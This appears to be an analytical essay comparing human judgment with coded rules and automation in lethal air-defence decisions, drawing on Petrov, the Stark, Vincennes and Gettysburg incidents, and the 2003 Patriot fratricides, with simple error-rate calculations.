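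This more accurate version supports the case for advance judgment. Podvig suggests that the most important safeguard may have been the Soviet decision, made years earlier, not to rely on launching missiles on warning alone. Planners could guard against a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds without foreseeing that cause, because they accepted that warnings could be wrong and designed a procedure that waited for stronger evidence. A rule that requires independent confirmation before any irreversible action can protect against errors its author never imagined. The Soviet Union could wait for confirmation because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack, but a ship has to decide whether an incoming missile is real before it hits.

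In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the rest recognised the order as an error. Petrov may therefore have underrated his colleagues when he believed that anyone else on his team would have raised the alarm, because only he had a civilian education and they had learned to give and obey orders. The incident is better evidence than Petrov's story that people can recognise a mistaken order, because it does not depend on one man's character or memory, though Podvig cites only one book for it. If software had carried out the order at every centre, presumably all of them would have gone on alert.

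People are better at catching such errors when they can compare two sources of information. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how American duty officers at lower-level command centres had two sets of displays. One showed data directly from some of the sensors, and the other showed the North American air defence command's analysis of data from all of them. An officer could therefore notice if the analysis showed missiles that the sensors had not detected.

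Comparing sources takes time, however. Petrov had minutes, but the operator in the strait had three seconds, so having someone like Petrov at that console would change very little. His case is mainly a reason to keep people involved when they have minutes to decide.

### When every source agrees and is wrong

Human interpretation can also fail badly. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan over a night and day in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers, using high-powered scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

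Petrov had grounds for doubt because his sources disagreed, while Ramos's sources all agreed. Ramos's sources may not have been independent, since soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see an enemy when something moves. A coded rule that required three matching reports would have authorised the same shot. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, though he accepts that software might have helped inform the decision that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions.

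Neither story shows how often people improve on a rule. For that, one would need to know how often they correct a rule that has failed and how often they depart from one that was right. Let $s$ be the share of cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer, $c$ the share of those that a person catches, and $f$ the share of the remaining cases in which the person wrongly overrides the rule. The rule alone fails in a share $s$ of cases. With a person able to override it, the share is

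$$s(1-c) + (1-s)f$$

which is smaller only when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{f}{c}$$

Whether a person with authority to override a rule reduces errors depends on how often unforeseen situations make the rule fail. In an invented example, the person catches 70 per cent of the rule's failures and wrongly overrides it in 2 per cent of other cases. If the rule fails in 10 per cent of cases, adding the person cuts the errors per thousand cases from 100 to 48. If it fails in only 0.5 per cent, adding the person raises them from 5 to about 21. The person reduces errors only when the rule's failure rate is above a threshold of just under 3 per cent. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are.

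### Cluttered and uncluttered settings

Surprises are much more common in some places than in others. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean and in structured airspace, where clutter is low and objects are fairly easy to distinguish with sensors. He contrasts these settings with a street in a ruined city. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers have to infer what these people intend from their behaviour and surroundings.

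This agrees with Hart's view that foresight varies from field to field, and is the most convincing reply to the objection about interpretation. If nearly everything in an area that meets the rule's conditions is an enemy missile, someone interpreting the rule will find few of its failures to correct and have many chances to make mistakes. The captain of a ship far from shore could therefore reasonably prefer the rule.

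Surprises are rarer in an uncluttered setting but no less serious. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. People made that decision, so it does not show that a machine would have done worse, but it does show that an unusual case in a fairly empty sky can be disastrous. A rule that is right 999 times in 1,000 may still be unacceptable if the remaining case is an airliner.

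Settings also change faster than people reclassify them. A ship can sail from open ocean into a crowded strait in a few hours with the same doctrine statements in force. An enemy who knows that a weapon works best in empty water has a reason to fight among fishing boats. Whoever approves the weapon for uncluttered settings has to predict where it will be when it fires, and that prediction can be upset by the same kinds of unforeseen events as the rest of the rule.

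### Whether a machine could interpret intent

A defender might reply that future systems could interpret orders. A commander would give the machine the six lines of intent along with the ROE, and the machine would detect that the bridge was gone or that the crew were surrendering. If this worked, it would answer the objection.

No published trial appears to have tested whether a system can recognise, under combat conditions, that an order no longer serves its purpose. A fair trial would give experienced officers and the system the same orders, intent and sensor data, in scenarios where one of the order's assumptions had failed without warning. Other scenarios would have to leave every assumption intact, because a system that abandoned its orders whenever anything looked odd would catch all the failures but still be useless. The trial would also need surprises that the system's developers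 had never seen, or it would only measure the developers' foresight.

The case against such systems is not proven either. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge", and he argues that more data and computing power will not remove the difference. That is a philosophical claim backed by combat experience, but it does not predict how often a particular system would misread a particular kind of order. A machine might give the right answer about the surrendering crew, and so save their lives, without judging in any sense that Ramos would accept.

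Even a machine that handled unforeseen cases well would create a difficulty for the argument from advance judgment. When the machine works out that the commander would have spared the surrendering crew, it is reasonable to call the decision the commander's. The ambulance case is different, because the commander had not decided what to do about a gunner hiding behind wounded men. The machine would be choosing between the patients and the soldiers under fire, and no human would have made that choice beforehand or at the time.

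## Three ships under rules of engagement: Stark, Vincennes and Gettysburg

People have often had only minutes to apply written rules to an approaching aircraft, and the US Navy has investigated some of the worst results in detail. In the three cases below, the rules allowed the captain to fire first. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark held its fire against an Iraqi aircraft and lost 37 sailors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.

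### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The Stark was patrolling in international waters, outside the war zones either country had declared. Iraq was not fighting the United States, but its pilots fired missiles at ships and might hit the wrong one.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. A redacted copy of his report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) provided under the Freedom of Information Act, quotes parts of the ROE then in force. Commanders had both a right and a responsibility to protect their ships, and the rules did not prevent them from acting against an imminent threat. They had to ask potentially hostile aircraft to identify themselves, repeat the request, then warn them, and then take further steps if the aircraft kept coming. One sentence read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

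In February, briefers had told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. An intelligence message in the days before the attack repeated the warning about an indiscriminate one. The day before the attack, the captain, Glenn Brindel, attended another briefing about recent Iraqi flights.

Sharp's timeline for the evening, in local time, includes these events. Distances are in nautical miles, each 1.85 km.

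- 20:15: Brindel learns that an Iraqi aircraft is heading south over the Gulf. He tells the tactical action officer, who is in charge of the control room, to watch it closely.
- 20:50: the man who operates the Phalanx gun and one of the fire-control radars leaves for the toilet.
- 20:57: Brindel goes from the bridge to his cabin.
- 21:01: the Stark's own radar picks up the aircraft.
- 21:03: the aircraft is 43 miles away. A petty officer asks to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer answers, "No, wait."
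- 21:05: at 32.5 miles, the aircraft turns towards the ship. Nobody in the control room notices.
- 21:07: the aircraft fires an Exocet missile. The tactical action officer now sees the turn, sends for Brindel and orders a warning.
- 21:08: the aircraft fires a second Exocet. The Stark broadcasts its first warning.
- 21:09: both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart.

An American radar plane had followed the aircraft for about an hour, and another ship, USS Coontz, had passed on its position every few minutes and described its course as a ship attack profile. The crew knew it was an Iraqi F-1 Mirage, a type that could carry Exocet missiles with a nominal range of 38 miles. But the tactical action officer expected it to fly past harmlessly, and the watch was getting ready to collect data for the report they would have to file afterwards.

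The test of hostile intent fits this case poorly. It depends on what the pilot means to do to the ship, and the crew had good reason to think that Iraq did not mean to attack an American frigate. The danger was that the pilot would fire without identifying the ship. A warning at 21:03 could have told him it was American while he was still outside missile range, though he might not have heard or believed it.

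The officers also disagreed about which standing order applied. Brindel thought the ship was at condition yellow, while the tactical action officer and others on watch thought it was at white, a lower state of alert.

The Navy blamed the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the Stark "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", and investigators accused Brindel of "laxness". The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* cites unnamed officials saying Sharp had recommended a court-martial. The Navy eventually allowed Brindel and one of his officers to resign. The House Armed Services Committee also investigated, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* considers Sharp's inquiry more authoritative because he cross-examined everyone involved,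 while the committee's staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

Of the three incidents, the attack on the Stark most supports the case for automatic weapons. The ship's Phalanx gun stayed in standby throughout the attack. In automatic mode, it would not have needed anyone to notice the attacking aircraft turn. Still, it might not have protected the ship. A badly connected wire had made it intermittently fail one of its tests, the crew had not fired it since 22 March, and the Stark never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

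### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised ROE. According to a review of the Vincennes inquiry by Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the new rules clarified commanders' authority to act when an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent, and stressed that they did not have to be shot at first. A new notice to pilots, issued in September 1987, warned that aircraft could be at risk if they ignored requests to identify themselves or behaved threateningly.

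The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes the main report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and separate reviews by Crowe and General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were shooting at the boats when Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Military aircraft also used the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. During the engagement, one of the cruiser's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell to the control-room floor.

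Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The table gives times in GMT.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | What the ship recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Civil transponder code | An operator marks the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | Climbing through 6,160 feet; same civil code | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
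| 06:51 | 29 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | The ship says it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; the regional commander agrees but says to warn it first |
| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | Climbing through 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator starts to report falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 | Climbing through 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship; several operators later remember an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

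The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar first detected it. When Rogers decided to fire, he had known of it as a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds.

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator's equipment received transponder replies from a set distance, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it moved. For almost 90 seconds the setting stayed on Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground may have sent a reply. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship.

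Fogarty could not fully explain the reports that the airliner was descending. The operator may have misread his display or called out distances that others heard as altitudes. Medical officers who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the altitude of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile hit.

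The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could easily have caught the mistake, because his display would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he trusted the operator and passed on the report. Rogers's large screens could not show altitude. Another officer had stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The ship's warnings addressed the airliner as an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft on the civilian distress frequency, and on the military one also as an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard the F-14 warning would have had no reason to think it was for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. Rogers nevertheless counted the pilot's silence as evidence of a threat.

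Fogarty found that no one on the American side had been negligent, and that Rogers had acted within the ROE on the information he had. He attributed much of the error to stress and lack of time, and said Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a gunfight. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check the reports, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

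### How far the revised rules contributed

Crowe's account partly supports the view that the revised rules helped cause the shootdown. He wrote that commanders in the Gulf had their duty to defend themselves "constantly" in mind, and that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise. Fogarty also listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire.

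But the older rules had already allowed a captain to fire before being attacked. A descending F-14 that ignored repeated warnings during a battle would probably have justified firing under either version. Rogers also held fire at 20 miles, although he had permission to shoot, partly because his crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The new rules did not lead to firing in every encounter, since USS Halsey had warned away a seemingly threatening Iranian F-14 the day before.

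Fogarty recommended leaving the ROE unchanged. His opinion deserves some weight because he had access to the secret text. But he was Central Command's director of policy and plans, so he was judging rules that his own command's ships were using. The Defense Department deleted most of the ROE from the public report, so outsiders can't easily check his conclusion.

The firing threshold calculated earlier helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the false reports. It depends on how bad a wrongful shot is compared with a missed attacker. Suppose that before the attack on the Stark, a captain considered a wrongful shot four times as bad as a missed attacker. He should fire only if he was more than 80 per cent sure that he faced an attacker. If the new rules led him to treat the two errors as equally bad, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. A captain who was 65 per cent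 sure would fire only under the new rules, but one who was 95 per cent sure would fire under either set.

The change therefore mattered only if Rogers's confidence fell between the old threshold and the new one. Nobody recorded how confident he was, and his superiors disagreed about what had persuaded him. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If so, false information had raised Rogers's confidence, and he might have fired under the old rules too. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive. He also thought the crew would probably have acted no differently if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, because a captain had to treat a possible hostile in the same way.

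Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it counts against the rules. If he was right, a captain applying them correctly could shoot down an airliner that was climbing normally inside its air corridor, even without the two worst errors. Crist's view implies that better reporting might have saved the airliner and that the wording of the rules mattered less.

The revision's effect is also hard to measure because every captain in the Gulf knew that 37 sailors had died on the Stark and that its captain had lost his career. That knowledge would have made them more willing to fire even if the rules had not changed. The attack and the revision came within months of each other and both encouraged captains to fire, so one later shootdown is not enough to separate their effects.

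### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The third incident involved a US Navy jet, not a foreign pilot whose intentions the crew had to judge. The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the carrier group had arrived seven days earlier and had launched its first strike on the Houthis a few hours before. The Houthis then fired drones and anti-ship missiles, sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group shot down two missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air.

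American jets were returning to the carrier at the same time. Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both. One interceptor destroyed its target, and the jet's two crew members ejected safely, according to a US Central Command statement from that day quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The other interceptor passed close enough to shake the second jet, then fell into the sea. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

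The Navy's code word "Bittersweet" warns that a ship may be about to fire on its own side. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that by the time commanders saw what was happening, shortly before midnight GMT, it was too late for the call to help. The Navy's 152-page command investigation, published in December 2025, describes a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

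The Navy said in a statement quoted by Janes that the cruiser and the rest of the strike group had too few chances to train together and lacked cohesion. It also criticised a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly called the shootdown preventable, despite the constant threat of attack.

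Under the standing US rules, the Gettysburg could defend itself and the carrier because the Houthis had already committed hostile acts. Once its crew believed the jets were missiles, the rules did little more to protect the jets, because a captain does not have to establish hostile intent before firing at a missile. Even a "weapons tight" order, which limits fire to targets identified as hostile, would not have helped, because the crew thought they had made that identification.

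The incident closely resembles the invented example in which a friendly jet matched a doctrine statement written for missiles, except that people made the identification. The returning jets were part of the same operation as the cruiser, so their presence was foreseeable.

### The same rules and different decisions

Comparing the Stark directly with the Vincennes is a little unfair, because the Navy's rules had changed in between. A closer comparison is USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes on the morning of the shootdown. Its sailors watched the same airliner under the same ROE. Some of them read its civil code and concluded that it was a routine Iranian passenger flight. They recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides separately judged the aircraft harmless, partly because of its course, its lack of radar signals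 and what he knew of the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

The Sides was in an easier position, since it was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Even so, the comparison shows that the ROE set out what a captain could do about hostile intent, but each captain had to decide whether the airliner was showing any.

Following the rules did not guarantee a good result either. The Stark's crew departed from their ROE by not warning the aircraft until it had fired. The Vincennes's crew killed 290 people, although Fogarty found that they had applied their ROE correctly.

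Rewording the rules after each disaster will mostly trade one kind of mistake for another. Telling crews to fire sooner might have helped the Stark, but it would have put more airliners at risk. Telling them to wait longer would protect airliners but leave ships more exposed. Waiting did not help Rogers, because in the extra minute and a half it took the aircraft to close from 20 miles to 10, he received false reports that it was descending.

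Several of Fogarty's recommendations would help a captain under almost any ROE, because they improve the information that crews act on without requiring anyone to decide in advance which mistake is worse. He wanted the large screens to show altitude and the transponder equipment to follow the selected aircraft. He suggested that ships identify an aircraft in radio warnings by its transponder code and position, so that pilots would know which aircraft the ship was addressing. He also wanted airliners to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where crews were unlikely to take them for attackers.

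### What software might have done

People made the decision to fire, or failed to make one, in all three cases, so the incidents cannot show how often an automatic weapon would make the same mistakes. The Vincennes case gives some reason to think a machine would have done better, because the combat system's data were right and the crew's reports were wrong. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that system.

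Even accurate data would not have identified the aircraft. The ship's radar operators could not tell how large it was. Its speed would not have settled the question either, because F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots and a climbing Airbus normally flew at 350 to 370. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil transponder codes and airline routes. The steady climb was better evidence that the aircraft was harmless, but Crowe argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. If someone who agreed with him had written an automatic firing rule, the ship might have fired at Flight 655 even with every measurement correct.

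The three incidents are also weak evidence of how often people get these decisions right, because investigators study failures much more closely than successes. The Gettysburg's strike group shot down four real threats on the night it lost the jet. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week, and crews recognised nearly all of them without a challenge. A classifier built from the record of challenges would therefore have had only two examples of airliners to learn from.

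## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

In Iraq in 2003, software made the first identification, a task people had done on the three ships. Twice in eleven days, the US Army's Patriot system mistakenly classified something as an incoming missile, and the interceptors fired in response killed three coalition airmen.

Patriot batteries were deployed to stop tactical ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. They were also allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

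### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British Board of Inquiry, which reconstructed what happened:

1. The pilot began to descend towards the base, following the published speeds and heights.
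2. A Patriot battery that was watching for ballistic missiles tracked the aircraft. Its flight profile now fitted the stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent the coded interrogation known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer.
4. The track now met every criterion, and the crew had about a minute to decide.
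5. They fired in self-defence. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly.

FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. They fired at a range of 25 km.

The system recognises hostile missiles by how they fly and by other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are sensible when an engineer does not know which army the battery will face, because leaving out one type of missile could get a crew killed. By March 2003, though, everyone knew the batteries would face Iraq, and the criteria could have been narrowed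 without anyone foreseeing this particular accident.

The rules of engagement made the broad criteria more dangerous. They let the battery fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, which is reasonable when the crew has a minute to decide. But the permission depended on the classification, so the crew could shoot at more objects when the software labelled more of them as anti-radiation missiles. The engineers had in effect loosened the rules, although no commander had changed them. The Board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from this sequence of events.

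The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Engaging early was a reasonable rule, because waiting might have been fatal against a real missile. But the crew's training had covered generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and had not focused on recognising false alarms, so the crew had little idea what to look for in the minute it had to decide.

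### A silent transponder and an isolated battery

The reason the Tornado did not respond is less certain. Ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any interrogation during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The crew could use the procedures for flying home with a broken IFF only if they knew it was broken.

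Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board suspected that this had made it harder to get the codes. Without that equipment, the crew also lacked the wider air picture, which would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF. If the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, Mode 1 codes would not have helped, and the missing air picture probably mattered more.

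US Central Command, which investigated separately, attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board listed the Tornado's IFF as one of eight contributory factors.

The longer list is more useful, because it was to be expected that some friendly aircraft would not answer an identification query. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it. If identification equipment is known to fail, a rule that treats silence as a sign of hostility needs some other way to protect friendly aircraft.

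Most of the eight factors were in place before the symbol appeared on the screen. Engineers had set the criteria, commanders had approved the ROE, and trainers had taught the crew what to do. Planners had written the return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed. All these people had exercised plenty of judgment in advance, but they had worked separately, and nobody had checked how their decisions would combine over Kuwait.

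### An F-16 and an F/A-18

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the jet fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no Americans. The Defense Science Board says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq every day. Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, described the crowding in his last e-mail home, and UPI (2003) reports that one of his top concerns was avoiding American Patriots. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him.

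Two accounts describe how Patriot batteries came to shoot down a Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of its inquiry. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why a jet had looked like a much faster missile.

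Hawley, who later led the Army's study of operator vigilance, gives a different account. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing, which allowed a second look at each target. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion level said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

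Central Command's summary is official but gives little detail. Hawley knew the investigators and the system well, but he was writing nearly fourteen years later. In Central Command's version, several people wrongly decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's nobody decided to fire. The standby order was supposed to put a human decision back into the engagement, but it failed because readying a launcher no longer had the effect the director expected.

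The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Like the reports that misled Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan, the batteries' detections may not have been independent. The same interference can cause false detections in radars of the same type that run the same software in the same area.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Even excellent software would have produced many false targets in this war, because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Iraq launched at least six others, which crews did not engage because of where they were going to land.

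Suppose the software recognises all $M$ real missiles and wrongly classifies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $N$ friendly sorties as missiles. The share of its "missiles" that are really friendly aircraft is

$$\frac{N\varepsilon}{N\varepsilon + M}$$

The table shows this calculation for the 2003 war and for a hypothetical war with the same number of sorties but 900 missiles. The error rates are illustrative.

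| Sorties wrongly classified | False targets | False share with 9 missiles | False share with 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

Even an error rate of one in 10,000 gives about four false targets beside nine real ones. By the firing threshold derived earlier, the crew should then fire only if they think a wrongful shot is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed missile. In the war with 900 missiles, the same software would show the same symbol on the screen, but the crew should fire even if a wrongful shot is 200 times as bad.

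The Defense Science Board identified roughly this mismatch between Patriot's design and the 2003 war. It described the system's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and said heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But the 2003 war had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged.

The actual results were of the same order as those in the middle row. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which excludes any misclassification that a crew caught in time. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

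The proportion of false alarms may have been even higher for anti-radiation missiles. The Central Command spokesperson quoted by Arms Control Today listed the weapons that Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait: two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and a cruise missile. If Iraq never fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, the software was wrong every time it classified a track as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, however rarely it did so.

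Errors this rare are hard to rule out by testing. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board points out that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each battery observed every sortie once, one error in 10,000 sorties would be one error in 600,000 observations. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was lower than that, testers would need about 1.8 million independent observations without an error. The test flights would also have to resemble wartime conditions, including broken transponders and interference.

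### What the crews had learned

A crew can still catch a rare error if its members expect errors. According to Hawley, the Army had taught crews not to expect them. It came out of the 1991 Gulf War very pleased with Patriot's automatic mode, then used less experienced crews and trained them less. The Army's own board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Operators practised the steps of an engagement until they qualified for the crew rota, but had little practice in deciding whether an engagement made sense.

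In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" and crews who did not take in what their displays showed. Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right, and slow to rebuild their understanding of a situation when the system suddenly goes wrong. He came to think that it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

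US policy required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but nobody had defined it clearly. Hawley writes that it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had somewhat more control, since they had a minute and could have held fire. The decision was formally theirs, but their role was close to nominal because their training, screen and rules all favoured firing and they had no outside information against it.

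In a 1992 paper, Hawley applied research on people and automation to air defence and argued for caution about automatic mode, but he persuaded no one. A warrant officer on the 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account of having been right, so it calls for some scepticism, but he makes only a modest claim for his field. He says specialists can predict what kinds of error a system will produce but are very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be.

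The Patriot failures in 2003 complicate the premise that rule-writers can foresee what matters. Someone foresaw this kind of failure eleven years earlier, but he had no authority over how the Army used the weapon. Rushed training also contributed to the Gettysburg's error in 2024, according to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the trouble further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers try it only near the end of development, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Hawley recalls testing an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could have changed the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

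The same article describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system did not stop a real missile. In 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software had grown during long continuous operation until the system could no longer track missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. An unexamined assumption about how soldiers would use the system can therefore cause it to miss a real missile as well as to fire at a false one.

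### What changed afterwards

Commanders introduced the standby order within ten days of losing the Tornado, but it did not prevent White's death. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile usually arrives too soon for a crew to ask for approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the right of self-defence in the standing US rules, at least in their 2005 edition. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

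The British investigation into the Tornado shootdown lasted 12 months, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, partly because investigators were waiting for a study of the aircraft's IFF and had trouble getting American technical data in a usable format. Publication took another two months. By then, the Ministry of Defence was acting on recommendations to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to make the cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

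The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot batteries, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It did not expect Patriot to fully adopt a successor system's components until around 2015.

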